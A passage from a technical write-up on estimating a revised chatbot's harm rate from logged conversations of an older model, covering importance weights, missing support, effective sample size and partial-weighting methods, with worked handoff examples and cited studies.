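An average square of 1.01 corresponds to a small change. For example, if the old model chose each of two tokens half the time, the new one chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. An average square of 1.05 corresponds to 61% and 39%. The table applies both values to 100,000 logged replies.

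| Tokens in the reply | Variance factor at 1.01 | Effective sample size | Variance factor at 1.05 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 61,000 | 11 | 8,700 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 37,000 | 130 | 760 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 14,000 | 17,000 | 6 |
| 500 | 145 | 690 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | about 1 |

The relevant length is the number of positions where the models differ. If both are certain of most tokens and differ at only 50, the first row applies even to a 500-token reply. The last row also shows a weakness of effective sample size as a diagnostic. When calculated from an actual log, it can never fall below 1, and it can be much too high if the log happens to contain none of the rare replies with enormous weights.

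*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which studies training language models on text from slightly older versions of themselves, calls this problem the "curse of the horizon". It notes that training systems often cap or discard extreme weights, which introduces bias. Harm labels are never negative, so capping the weights in an unnormalised sum can only bias the estimated harm rate downward.

Landesberg and Narayan simulated the effect of output length with exact probabilities, drawing tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. For medium and large policy changes, the share of the old policy's output that was typical of the new one fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, while the typical error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. They conclude that no estimator that uses only logs can overcome this limit.

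The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because its outcome depended only on the first token. Weighting each record by the ratio for that token alone would have been unbiased and much more precise. The error came from multiplying in hundreds of ratios for tokens that had no effect on the outcome. In a real reply, nobody knows in advance which words matter. But the example shows why defining actions as classes, such as refusals and full answers, adds so much precision for a team that can accept the loss of consistency. Replies with no wording in common can also overlap in meaning, and Xiang and colleagues use that overlap to compare models.

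### Later turns that depend on earlier answers

Each reply in a conversation affects what the user types next. Suppose the old model always refused to discuss drug doses, and users who asked about them gave up. The new model answers, and some users then ask what happens if they take more. The old model's log contains no such follow-up question, so overlap fails at the second turn, even if the old model would have answered that question.

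If the old model usually but not always refused, the log contains some of these longer conversations, but each one's weight is a product of ratios from every turn, so a few conversations can dominate the estimate. This problem can be severe in medical records, where each treatment also depends on what happened before. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, compared a language model's treatment choices with those of clinicians for 500 patients and got an effective sample size of 2.1. One patient carried 63% of the total weight, even though Lee et al. had capped the ratio for each treatment step and the cap affected 89% of the steps. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a learned treatment policy on 44,894 stroke patients and got an effective sample size of 94, with a largest weight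 of about $10^{15}$.

Neither study concerns chat, and a policy that departs from the logged decisions at almost every step is harder to evaluate than a minor revision of a chatbot. Evaluating one reply at a time avoids multiplying weights across turns, but the old model still helped shape the conversations that supply the prefixes.

### New kinds of users and requests

A launch in a new country, or a contract with a school, changes who uses the service and what they ask. This is a change in the contexts, and weights based on actions cannot correct it. With full support, the average weight within any context is

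$$\mathbb{E}[w\mid x]=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}=1,$$

so each kind of context keeps the share of the total weight that it had in the old traffic.

In the handoff example with acute crises, 5% of conversations involved a crisis, and 4% of handoffs in those conversations ended in harm, compared with 0.5% in the rest. A system that always hands off therefore has a harm rate of 0.675%. If a partnership with a hospital doubles the share of crises to 10%, the true rate rises to 0.85%, but the estimate from the action weights stays at 0.675%. To correct the estimate, the team has to multiply each weight by a second ratio, the context's share of the new traffic divided by its share of the old. Here that ratio is 2 for crises and about 0.95 for everything else.

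The second ratio requires a forecast of the new traffic, and the old traffic must overlap with it. If the old service had no users under 13, the team has no records from that group to count more heavily. Xiang and colleagues, like most researchers who compare models on logged prompts, assume that the prompts for both models come from the same distribution, so their method corrects for a change of model but not for a change in users.

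### What the estimates do when support is missing

None of the usual estimators fails visibly when support is missing. Each returns a number that includes some value for the unobserved actions. Let $U(x)$ be the set of actions that the new model might take in context $x$ and the old one never took. The average of the unnormalised estimate over repeated logs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H_{\mathrm{IPW}}]=H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)\Big].$$

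*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the same result for rewards, where the size of the bias is the expected reward on the unsupported actions. The estimate in effect assigns those actions a value of zero. This error is cautious when the outcome is a reward such as a click, because zero is the worst value, but zero is the best value when the outcome is harm, so the unnormalised estimate always makes the new model look safer than it is.

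The self-normalised estimate also needs full support, because it assigns unsupported actions the weighted average harm rate of the supported ones. For unsupported actions, the doubly robust estimate relies entirely on its prediction model, because there are no logged records to correct the predictions.

Suppose a rule in the old service blocked 5% of requests and the model answered the rest. The new service uses the same model without the rule. Answers to the blocked requests would cause harm 5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for other answers.

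| Method | Harm rate it gives the blocked requests | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 5% | 0.535% |
| Unnormalised weights | 0% | 0.285% |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.3% | 0.300% |
| Doubly robust, with a predictor that treats blocked requests like the rest | 0.3% | 0.300% |

Replacing the old system's zero probability with a small positive number does not change the estimate, because the log has no answered requests to apply it to. From the data alone, we can conclude only that the true rate is between 0.285%, if no blocked request would lead to harm, and 5.285%, if all of them would.

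The average weight can show that the new system takes actions with no support, because its expected value is 1 minus the share of such actions. For example, if 95,000 of 100,000 logged requests have a weight of 1 and the other 5,000 have a weight of 0, the average is 0.95. The effective sample size is still 95,000, which gives little sign of the problem. The team should check the average before self-normalising, which rescales it to 1. A low average can also mean that the log has missed some rare, very large weights, in which case the weighted estimate is also unreliable.

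Near-zero weights cause a similar problem even when support is complete. In a simulation by Xiang and colleagues, with 1,000 labelled records and a large shift between the old and new distributions, almost every weight was close to zero. The correction term of the doubly robust estimate then had almost no effect, so the predictor's errors remained.

### A benchmark in which healthier weights did not help

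Landesberg and Narayan provide the most direct test of these diagnostics on language models. They took 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and generated replies with five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The four target policies were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-5 scored every reply for quality. Landesberg and Narayan also collected scores from a cheaper model, the *judge*, and calibrated them against GPT-5's. They sampled without truncation, so truncated lists cannot explain the results.

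| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | After stabilising | Coverage of typical replies | Inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% for each of the three changed policies. For the identical copy, every weight should have been exactly 1, which would have made the effective sample size 100%. It was 26%, so the recomputed probabilities contained substantial errors. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the model host returned inconsistent results and that adding up log-probabilities introduced rounding errors.

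They then *stabilised* the weights by replacing each with a value that depends only on the judge's score. The procedure fits one step function that rises with the score and another that falls, then combines both with a constant weight of 1 to minimise the variance. This raised the effective sample size to more than 80% for every policy. But when they ranked the five policies with the stabilised weights, they ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, and identified the best policy 19% of the time, against 20% by chance. When they instead generated new replies and scored them with the calibrated judge, they ordered about 94% of pairs correctly.

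The ranking was probably poor because the stabilised weights were nearly equal. An effective sample size of 95.4% means that the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22 around their average of 1, so the weighted average of any score must lie within 0.22 standard deviations of the old model's plain average. Equal weights would give an effective sample size of 100% but would reproduce the old model's result. Stabilising also cut the typical error of the estimates by 84%, to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with the poor ranking because the error figure leaves out the unhelpful policy, and estimates close to the old model's average will look accurate if the remaining policies are about as good as the old one.

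#### The lower bound and the coverage gate

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure differently, with a lower bound on the standard error of any estimate that averages importance-weighted outcomes. Choose a set $\mathcal{T}$ of prompts and replies that are typical of the new model. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the new model's output in that set and $\beta$ the share of the old model's. The average weight inside the set is $\alpha/\beta$, so the squared weights in it contribute at least $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2=\alpha^2/\beta$ to the average square, and more if they are uneven. This gives

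$$\mathrm{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_{\mathcal T}\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how uneven the weights are within the set. The term $\sigma_{\mathcal T}$ is the smallest standard deviation that the outcome has for any fixed prompt and reply in the set.

To measure $\beta$, they calculate how improbable each reply is under the new model, per token. They set a limit that 90% of the new model's own replies fall below, then find the share of logged replies that also fall below it. They call this share *target-typicality coverage* and propose not relying on logs when it is below 70%. The three changed policies scored between 19% and 49%.

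The benchmark supports this threshold only weakly. No policy scored between 49.4% and 79.6%, so any limit in that range would have sorted the four policies the same way. An identical model should score 90%, but the copy scored 79.6%, which shows that measurement error alone can move a score half the distance from 90% to the limit. Among the changed policies, the one with the highest coverage also had the most inflated standard error. Coverage of 19% to 49% makes $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ only 1.3 to 2.1, so most of the inflation must come from uneven weights within the set, which coverage does not measure. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot separate the effect of poor coverage from that of inaccurate probabilities.

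The threshold is even harder to apply to harm. It was set for about 5,000 records and a detectable difference of 0.02 in average quality, which is 20 times a harm rate of 0.1%. If the old model had no support on 5% of requests and otherwise behaved like the new one, coverage would fall only from 90% to about 86%, which easily passes the threshold. The lower bound on the standard error can also be uninformative. If a grader always gives the same label to the same text, $\sigma_{\mathcal T}$ is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the standard error is not negative. So although a low coverage score is a good reason to distrust weighted logs, a high score is weak evidence that the logs cover the harmful cases.

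### When the weights are known: choosing the best of N replies

Some changes to a system leave no doubt about support. In *best-of-N sampling*, the service generates $N$ replies with the old model and sends the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the importance weights then depend only on ranks. Let $F$ be the share of the model's possible replies to a prompt that score below the logged one. The logged reply wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$, and it could have been any of the $N$ draws. Ignoring ties, its weight is

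$$w=N\,F^{N-1}.$$

With $N=8$, a reply in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.06, and one at the very top has a weight of 8. The team doesn't need token probabilities, because it can estimate $F$ by generating more replies and scoring them. The weight can never exceed $N$, however long the reply is.

Precision still falls as $N$ grows. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the old system, so the average squared weight is

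$$\int_0^1 N^2F^{2N-2}\,dF=\frac{N^2}{2N-1},$$

and the effective sample size is about $2n/N$ for large $N$. Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on 3,973 school mathematics problems, using one graded answer per problem. The formula predicts effective sample sizes of 931 at $N=8$, 31 at $N=256$ and 16 at $N=512$. They measured about 25 at $N=256$ and about 10 at $N=512$, somewhat below the prediction, probably because they had to estimate the ranks from 511 other answers.

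At $N=256$, the weighted estimates of accuracy were off by at most one percentage point on average, but their 95% intervals were 63 to 74 points wide. Doubly robust intervals were narrower but contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time. So full support and reliable weights remove the bias but don't guarantee a useful estimate. The method is practical for small $N$, and a team could use it to evaluate a safety filter that picks the least risky of four or eight replies. The estimate would depend mainly on harmful replies that the filter had ranked as safe, because those carry the largest weights.

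### Reading the diagnostics

Published thresholds for the effective sample size differ. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites 10% of the records as a common minimum. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 30%, which limits the increase in variance to a factor of 3.3. A percentage is the wrong unit for rare harm, because the expected number of harms also depends on how many records there are. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an effective sample size of 10% gives about 100 expected harms with a million records, but only 0.5 with 5,000.

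An overall figure can also hide a gap in the conversations that matter most. In the example with acute crises, the effective sample size is about 6,900 out of 100,000, but only about 50 of the handoffs come from crises, and the team should expect two harms among them. The team therefore needs to repeat the checks within each high-risk group, using the weights from before any capping or stabilising.

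| Check | A good result permits | A bad result requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the rules, filters, tools and sampling limits of both systems | Weighting in all contexts, if the other checks also pass | New data for actions the old system could never take, or an explicit assumption about their harm |
| Evaluate the old model as if it were the new one; all weights should be 1 | Use of the recorded or recomputed probabilities | Correcting the probabilities before evaluating any new model |
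| Average the weights before normalising; the result should be near 1 | Normalising the weights | A search for unsupported actions or missing large weights |
| Calculate the effective sample size from raw weights, overall and by risk group | A weighted estimate, if enough harms are expected among the effective records | Coarser actions, an assumption that lets other records count, or new replies |
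| Find the largest weight as a share of the total | Ordinary error estimates, if no record dominates | Treating the result as evidence about a few conversations, not a harm rate |
| Measure the coverage of typical replies (Landesberg and Narayan suggest at least 70%) | Further checks, but no conclusion about rare harms | Generating and grading new replies where text is enough to judge harm |
| Compare the expected users and requests with those in the log | Use of the old mix of contexts | Context weights for groups whose share has changed, and new data for groups absent from the log |

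## Giving partial weight to records that do not match

In the handoff example, the strict rule uses 10,000 conversations and ignores the 90,000 in which the old system answered in full. The same problem arises in medicine. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that when a deterministic policy is evaluated, only a tiny fraction of patient histories get any weight unless the policy is very similar to what physicians already do.

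Si and colleagues propose *generalized compatibility weighting*, which counts a non-matching record as a small fraction of a matching one. They developed it and a companion method, which uses windows around treatment thresholds, for deterministic rules and continuous outcomes such as blood counts. They did not study text or rare harms, but the algebra also applies to a chat log, and it shows what a team assumes when it gives partial weight to the other 90,000 conversations.

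### Scoring a record that does not match

The method replaces the yes-or-no test for a match with a score. Let $p=\mu(d(x)\mid x)$ be the old system's chance of taking the new system's action $d(x)$. A record scores 1 if it matches and $\gamma$ if it doesn't:

$$m_i=\mathbf{1}\{a_i=d(x_i)\}+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i\neq d(x_i)\},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The strict estimate divides each match by $p$. Generalized compatibility weighting divides each score by the average score the old system earns in that context:

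$$D=p+\gamma(1-p),\qquad w_i=\frac{m_i}{D}.$$

This stabilising denominator keeps the average weight at 1 in every context. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the strict weights, and setting $\gamma=1$ gives every record a weight of 1, so the estimate is the old system's harm rate.

When matches are scarce, even a small $\gamma$ has a large effect. Suppose the team in the handoff example counts each full answer as a tenth of a handoff. Then $D=0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.19$, each handoff weighs 5.26 and each full answer weighs 0.526. Since there are nine times as many full answers as handoffs, full answers receive 47% of the total weight. The estimated harm rate is 1.21%, but the true rate for handoffs is 0.5%.

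### Limiting the bias

Let $\theta=p/D$ be the share of a context's weight that goes to matching records. For a single decision, Si and colleagues show that the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]-H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\big(1-\theta(x)\big)\big(h_{\neg d}(x)-h(x,d(x))\big)\Big].$$

The $D$ under the expectation is the distribution of contexts, as in earlier formulas, not the denominator. $h_{\neg d}(x)$ is the average harm rate of the other actions, weighted by how often the old system took them. The bias therefore depends on how much weight the non-matching records get and how much their harm rate differs from that of the new action.

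The difference in harm is unknown, so the method limits the weight. The analyst chooses a bias-control parameter $\varepsilon$ and requires $1-\theta\le\varepsilon$, which holds when

$$\gamma\le\frac{\varepsilon\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

Si and colleagues set $\varepsilon=c\,n^{-k}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. Their benchmark is $c=1$ and $k=0.5$, so $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$. Because $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as the log grows, the estimate converges to the true value under the usual assumptions, including overlap and correct logging probabilities.

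The full procedure for a log with $T$ decisions per conversation is as follows.

1. Compute $\varepsilon$ and divide it by $T$ to get an allowance for each decision.
2. Look up or estimate the old system's probability $p$ of the new system's action at each decision.
3. Set $\gamma$ to the largest value that the allowance permits.
4. Score each decision and divide by $D$.
5. Multiply the weights within each conversation.
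6. Divide the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights.

In the handoff example, $\varepsilon=0.05$ gives $\gamma\approx0.0058$, so it takes 171 full answers to count as much as one handoff.

### What the estimate describes

Substituting the largest permitted $\gamma$ into the denominator gives $D=p/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the weights for a single decision become

$$w_i=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)/p & \text{if the record matches},\\[2pt] \varepsilon/(1-p) & \text{if it does not}.\end{cases}$$

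These are the ordinary importance weights for a different target policy:

$$\pi_\varepsilon(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if } a=d(x),\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,\mu(a\mid x)/(1-p) & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

Dividing $\pi_\varepsilon$ by $\mu$ gives the two weights. The method therefore estimates the harm rate of a system that follows the new policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise deviates from it as the old system did. In the example, that system hands off 95% of users and answers the other 5% in full.

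If $\varepsilon$ is the same in every context, the unnormalised estimate also splits into two parts:

$$\hat H_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat H+\varepsilon\,\hat H_{\neg d},\qquad \hat H_{\neg d}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i\ne d(x_i)\}}{1-p(x_i)}\,y_i .$$

Here $\hat H$ is the strict estimate, and $\hat H_{\neg d}$ estimates the harm rate of the actions that the new system will *not* take. The non-matching records enter only through $\hat H_{\neg d}$, which we can compute from the log and subtract to recover $\hat H$ exactly. The 90,000 full answers therefore add no information about handoffs. They pull a noisy estimate towards a more stable one, which statisticians call *shrinkage*.

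The weights do not track resemblance to a match in the way the method's name suggests. Si and colleagues treat a high $p$ as a sign of resemblance, and $\gamma$ rises with $p$, but after the division by $D$, non-matching records have the same total share, $\varepsilon$, in every context. A non-matching record's weight also does not depend on what the old system did instead. If it gave a curt refusal in one conversation and dangerous instructions in another with the same $p$, both records weigh $\varepsilon/(1-p)$.

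#### Very high and zero match probabilities

The formula for $\gamma$ gives a value above 1 whenever $p$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $p=0.99$, a matching record would have a weight of 0.96 and a non-matching one a weight of 5. This contradicts the definition, which requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, but the published algorithm does not cap it. A team should set $\gamma=1$ in such contexts. Every record there then has a weight of 1, and the share of non-matching records is $1-p$, which is already below $\varepsilon$.

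At the other extreme, partial weights do not correct for missing support. If $p=0$, the published steps divide zero by zero. The simplified weights avoid that error, but their average in those contexts is $\varepsilon$ instead of 1, so the unnormalised estimate still counts the unsupported actions as harmless.

#### Several decisions

The evaluated system deviates from the new policy with probability $\varepsilon/T$ at each of $T$ decisions, so it follows that policy throughout with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This description also holds when a user's later messages depend on earlier replies. The published bias formula for several decisions is less general because its proof requires that earlier treatments not affect later measurements. This condition holds in the main simulation, where the six-month blood count does not depend on the first treatment, but it fails in almost any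 conversation.

#### Softening in medical research

Researchers who evaluate treatment policies have used a similar method, called *softening*, for years. Tang and Wiens (2021) describe a common version in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which takes the recommended action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and divides the remaining probability equally among the other actions. They acknowledge that this estimates the value of the softened policy, which they consider usually close enough to the original. They also report that analysts typically set $\varepsilon$ by a rule of thumb, for example at 0.01.

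With two actions, this is the same as generalized compatibility weighting for one decision. With more than two, dividing $\varepsilon$ equally among the non-recommended actions can create large new weights. Suppose there are three actions, $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the old system took one of the non-recommended actions only 0.1% of the time. A record of that action would get a weight of $0.025/0.001=25$. If $\varepsilon$ is instead divided in proportion to how often the old system took each non-recommended action, the rare action gets the same small weight as any other non-match.

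### New models that sample their replies

A new model that chooses at random has no single action to match, but a team can apply the same idea by blending each importance weight with 1:

$$w_i^{(\lambda)}=(1-\lambda)\,w_i+\lambda .$$

The estimate then describes a service that uses the new model with probability $1-\lambda$ and the old one with probability $\lambda$, so on average it equals $(1-\lambda)H(\pi)+\lambda H(\mu)$. For example, the revised service hands off 60% of users, and its weights are 6 for handoffs and 0.44 for full answers. Blending with $\lambda=0.05$ changes the weights to 5.75 and 0.47 and moves the estimated harm rate from 1.1% to 1.14%, closer to the old system's 1.85%.

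For a deterministic system, the blend gives the same weights as generalized compatibility weighting if $\lambda=\varepsilon/(1-p)$, which is 0.056 in the original example. It needs no cap, because a non-matching record never weighs more than 1.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses this blend at every step of treatment, mixing a learned policy with 10% of the clinicians' estimated behaviour. With a constant rate per step, the chance of reverting to the clinicians' behaviour at least once grows with the number of decisions, and would reach 88% over 20 decisions ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Dividing the allowance by the number of decisions, as Si and colleagues do, prevents this growth.

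A small $\lambda$ barely helps with free text, because blending multiplies the variance of the weights by only $(1-\lambda)^2$. In the earlier case of 100,000 replies of 200 tokens with an average squared per-token ratio of 1.05, $\lambda=0.05$ raises the effective sample size only from 5.8 to 6.4.

If $\lambda$ is large enough to help, the estimate is mostly the old model's result. Landesberg and Narayan include an optional step that blends the weights with 1 until their variance is at most a set limit, which is 1 by default. They apply it after stabilising the weights, when the variance is already far below that limit. Their raw weights for the changed system prompt had an effective sample size of 0.6%, so applying the step directly to those weights would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.92. The estimate would then be 92% the old model's average, so it would be a reasonable forecast only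 if little has changed.

### Adding a prediction model

Si and colleagues also put the partial weights into a doubly robust estimate, which they call the augmented form. For a single decision it is

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{aug}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat h(x_i,d(x_i))+w_i\big(y_i-\hat h(x_i,d(x_i))\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat h$ is the prediction model. They prove that this form keeps the doubly robust guarantee, again because $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

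For any fixed $\varepsilon$, however, even a perfect prediction model does not remove the bias. The correction for a non-matching record is the harm from the action the old system took minus the predicted harm from the action the *new* system would take. Strict matching gives these records zero weight, so the mismatch has no effect, but partial weights add back the same bias as before. In the handoff example with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the estimate is still 0.575% when the model correctly predicts a 0.5% harm rate for handoffs, because 5% of the correction comes from full answers, which do harm 2% of the time.

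The team can correct this by comparing each outcome with the prediction for the action in the record, $\hat h(x_i,a_i)$. If the predictor's error (prediction minus truth) is a constant $e_1$ on the new system's action and a constant $e_0$ on the others, the bias becomes $\varepsilon(e_1-e_0)$, which is zero when the predictions are correct. If the predictor predicts a harm rate of 0.8% for handoffs instead of 0.5%, and its prediction for full answers is correct, the bias is 0.015 percentage points, a fifth of what it was. The team needs a prediction for every action in the log, which is easy to produce for handoffs and full answers but much harder for free text.

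### The HIV simulation and the trial

The main simulation imitates two treatment decisions over a year of HIV care. The outcome is the patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that the virus destroys. Baseline counts average 450. The first decision follows the baseline count, and the second follows another count at six months. Patients with lower counts are more likely to be treated, so the treated and untreated groups differ from the start. Si and colleagues evaluated every rule of the form "treat if the count is at or below a threshold" on a grid of thresholds for the two decisions, and repeated this 500 times at each of three sample sizes. The table shows averages over all the rules, using normalised weights and the benchmark $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$.

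| Patients | Variance, strict | Variance, partial | Effective sample size, strict | Effective sample size, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 504 | 399 | 76.8 | 88.0 |
| 500 | 190 | 165 | 192.7 | 210.2 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 94 | 384.9 | 409.6 |

With 200 patients, partial weights lowered the variance by about 20% and raised the effective sample size by about 15%. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the rules rose slightly, from 0.728 to 0.756. Borrowing more lowered the variance further. With 200 patients, the variance was 448 when $c$ was halved and 321 when it was doubled.

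The gain in effective sample size comes almost entirely from the choice of $\varepsilon$. With 200 patients, $\varepsilon$ is 7.1%, or 3.5% for each decision. Multiplying every fully matching weight by $0.965^2$ should raise the effective sample size by about 15%, and it did. The same calculation predicts a 13% fall in variance, but the variance fell by more than that. The prediction relies on large-sample theory, which overestimated the variance for partial weights at this sample size. The analytical variance was 485, and the simulated variance was 399.

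A prediction model reduced variance more than partial weights did. With 200 patients, the ordinary doubly robust estimate, which uses a prediction model, had a variance of 283, 44% lower than with strict weighting. Adding partial weights lowered it to 247. But a later CD4 count is easy to predict from an earlier one, and few things in a chat log predict rare harm nearly as well.

Si and colleagues then applied the method to 1,043 participants in an AIDS trial who had been randomly assigned to one of two drug combinations. Partial weights lowered the variance by 5% and raised the effective sample size from 515 to 548. Conditions were far more favourable than in most model logs because every participant had a 50% chance of either treatment. The median estimated value of the best rule fell from 378.6 to 377.3; a fall is expected when a small share of the alternative treatment is mixed in.

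The rules kept the same order under partial weights as under strict ones, with a rank correlation of 1.000. This is close to a mathematical necessity. With one decision and two actions, the average outcome under a rule and the average outcome under its exact opposite add up to the same total, $S$, for every rule. If $V$ is the value of a rule, the method estimates

$$(1-\varepsilon)V+\varepsilon(S-V)=(1-2\varepsilon)V+\varepsilon S,$$

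which preserves the order of the rules for any constant $\varepsilon$ below one half. With three or more actions the order can change.

Si and colleagues argue that a small bias matters little in their field because the best rule depends on relative values. That argument is reasonable for choosing between treatments, but it does not apply to a developer who wants to know whether a model's harm rate is below 0.1%, because the bias directly affects the estimated rate. The published result tables include the variance and ranking accuracy of the estimated values, but not their bias.

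### What the bias does to a harm rate

Let $h_1$ be the new system's harm rate and $h_0$ the harm rate of the actions it would not take, averaged over the same contexts. With a constant $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{bias}=\varepsilon\,(h_0-h_1).$$

The consequences differ for worse and safer systems. If the new action is more harmful than those it replaces, the estimate understates the difference by a share $\varepsilon$. Suppose full answers do harm 0.5% of the time and handoffs 2%. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the expected estimate is 1.925%, which misses 0.075 of the 1.5 percentage points. The missed share is slightly larger when the difference is measured from the old system's overall rate. It is then $\varepsilon/(1-p)$, or 5.6% here. A team worried about missing a serious deterioration can probably accept this error, provided the new action has support in the log.

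The error can be much larger in relative terms when the new system is safer. Suppose full answers do harm 2% of the time and handoffs only 0.01%. The expected estimate is then

$$0.95\times0.01\%+0.05\times2\%\approx0.11\%,$$

or 11 times the true rate. A system that should pass a limit of 0.1% by a wide margin would fail it, and collecting more records with the same $\varepsilon$ would only make the wrong answer more precise. Some developers may prefer an error in this direction. But if users stay with the more harmful old system because its replacement appears to fail, the error does harm too.

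The benefit is the lower variance. For rare harms and a constant $p$, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat H_\varepsilon)\approx\frac1n\Big[(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{h_1}{p}+\varepsilon^2\,\frac{h_0}{1-p}\Big].$$

When matches are scarce, the term with $p$ in the denominator dominates. Partial weights multiply that term by $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so at $\varepsilon=0.05$ the standard error falls by only about 5%, whether $p$ is 10% or 0.1%. Halving the standard error would require $\varepsilon$ to be about one half, and then half of the estimate would describe actions that the new system never takes. The reduction is also small when a conversation contains several decisions. With three handoff decisions at 10% each, a fully matching conversation has a weight of 951 instead of 1,000.

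Normalising can hide a lack of handoffs in the log. With 1,000 conversations and $p=0.1\%$, there is a 37% chance that the log has none. The normalised strict estimate is then zero divided by zero, so the analyst can see the problem. With partial weights, every record in such a log has the same weight, so the normalised estimate is about 2%, which is the harm rate of full answers and uses no data on handoffs.

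### The handoff example with partial weights

In the original example, handoffs do harm 0.5% of the time and full answers 2%. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each handoff weighs 9.5 instead of 10, and each full answer 0.056 instead of zero. The expected estimate is

$$0.95\times0.5\%+0.05\times2\%=0.575\%,$$

so the bias is 0.075 percentage points for a log of any size. The *root-mean-square error* combines bias and random error, as the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. The table gives all three in percentage points. The "best" rows use the $\varepsilon$ that minimises the error, which a real team could not calculate because it depends on the true harm rate.

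| Conversations | Choice of $\varepsilon$ | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 (strict) | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 0.22% (best) | 0.003 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 0.32% (benchmark, $1/\sqrt n$) | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0 (strict) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% (benchmark, $1/\sqrt n$) | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
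| 1,000 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 17% (best) | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

With 100,000 conversations, giving full answers a 5% share raises the error by 42%, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ reduces it noticeably. With 1,000 conversations, partial weights reduce the error only slightly, from 0.71 percentage points to 0.68 at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.64 at best. All of these errors are larger than the 0.5% harm rate. A log of 1,000 conversations contains, on average, only half a harmful handoff, and reweighting full answers cannot make up for that. A fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 improves on the strict estimate only in logs of fewer than about 8,600 conversations. A log of that size would contain about four harmful handoffs.

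The effective sample size depends only on the weights, as *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) also points out, so it does not reveal the problem. In the larger log, $\varepsilon=0.05$ raises the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 11,100 while the error grows.

### Choosing $\varepsilon$

To find the best value, write $\Delta=h_0-h_1$ for the difference in harm, $V_1=h_1/(np)$ for the variance of the strict estimate, and $V_0=h_0/(n(1-p))$ for the variance of the estimated harm rate of the other actions. Leaving out a negligible term, the mean squared error is

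$$\mathrm{MSE}(\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon^2\Delta^2+(1-\varepsilon)^2V_1+\varepsilon^2V_0 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{V_1}{V_1+V_0+\Delta^2}.$$

At this value, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^*}$ times that of the strict estimate. Any $\varepsilon$ between zero and $2\varepsilon^*$ gives a smaller error than the strict estimate, and any larger $\varepsilon$ gives a greater one.

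Finding $\varepsilon^*$ is difficult because it depends on $h_1$, the harm rate the team is trying to estimate. The log shows fairly precisely that full answers do harm 2% of the time, but it contains much less evidence about handoffs. In the table, only the true harm rate of handoffs varies, and the other figures are the same as in the example.

| True harm rate of handoffs | Best $\varepsilon$ with 1,000 conversations | Best $\varepsilon$ with 100,000 conversations |
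|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 0.22% |
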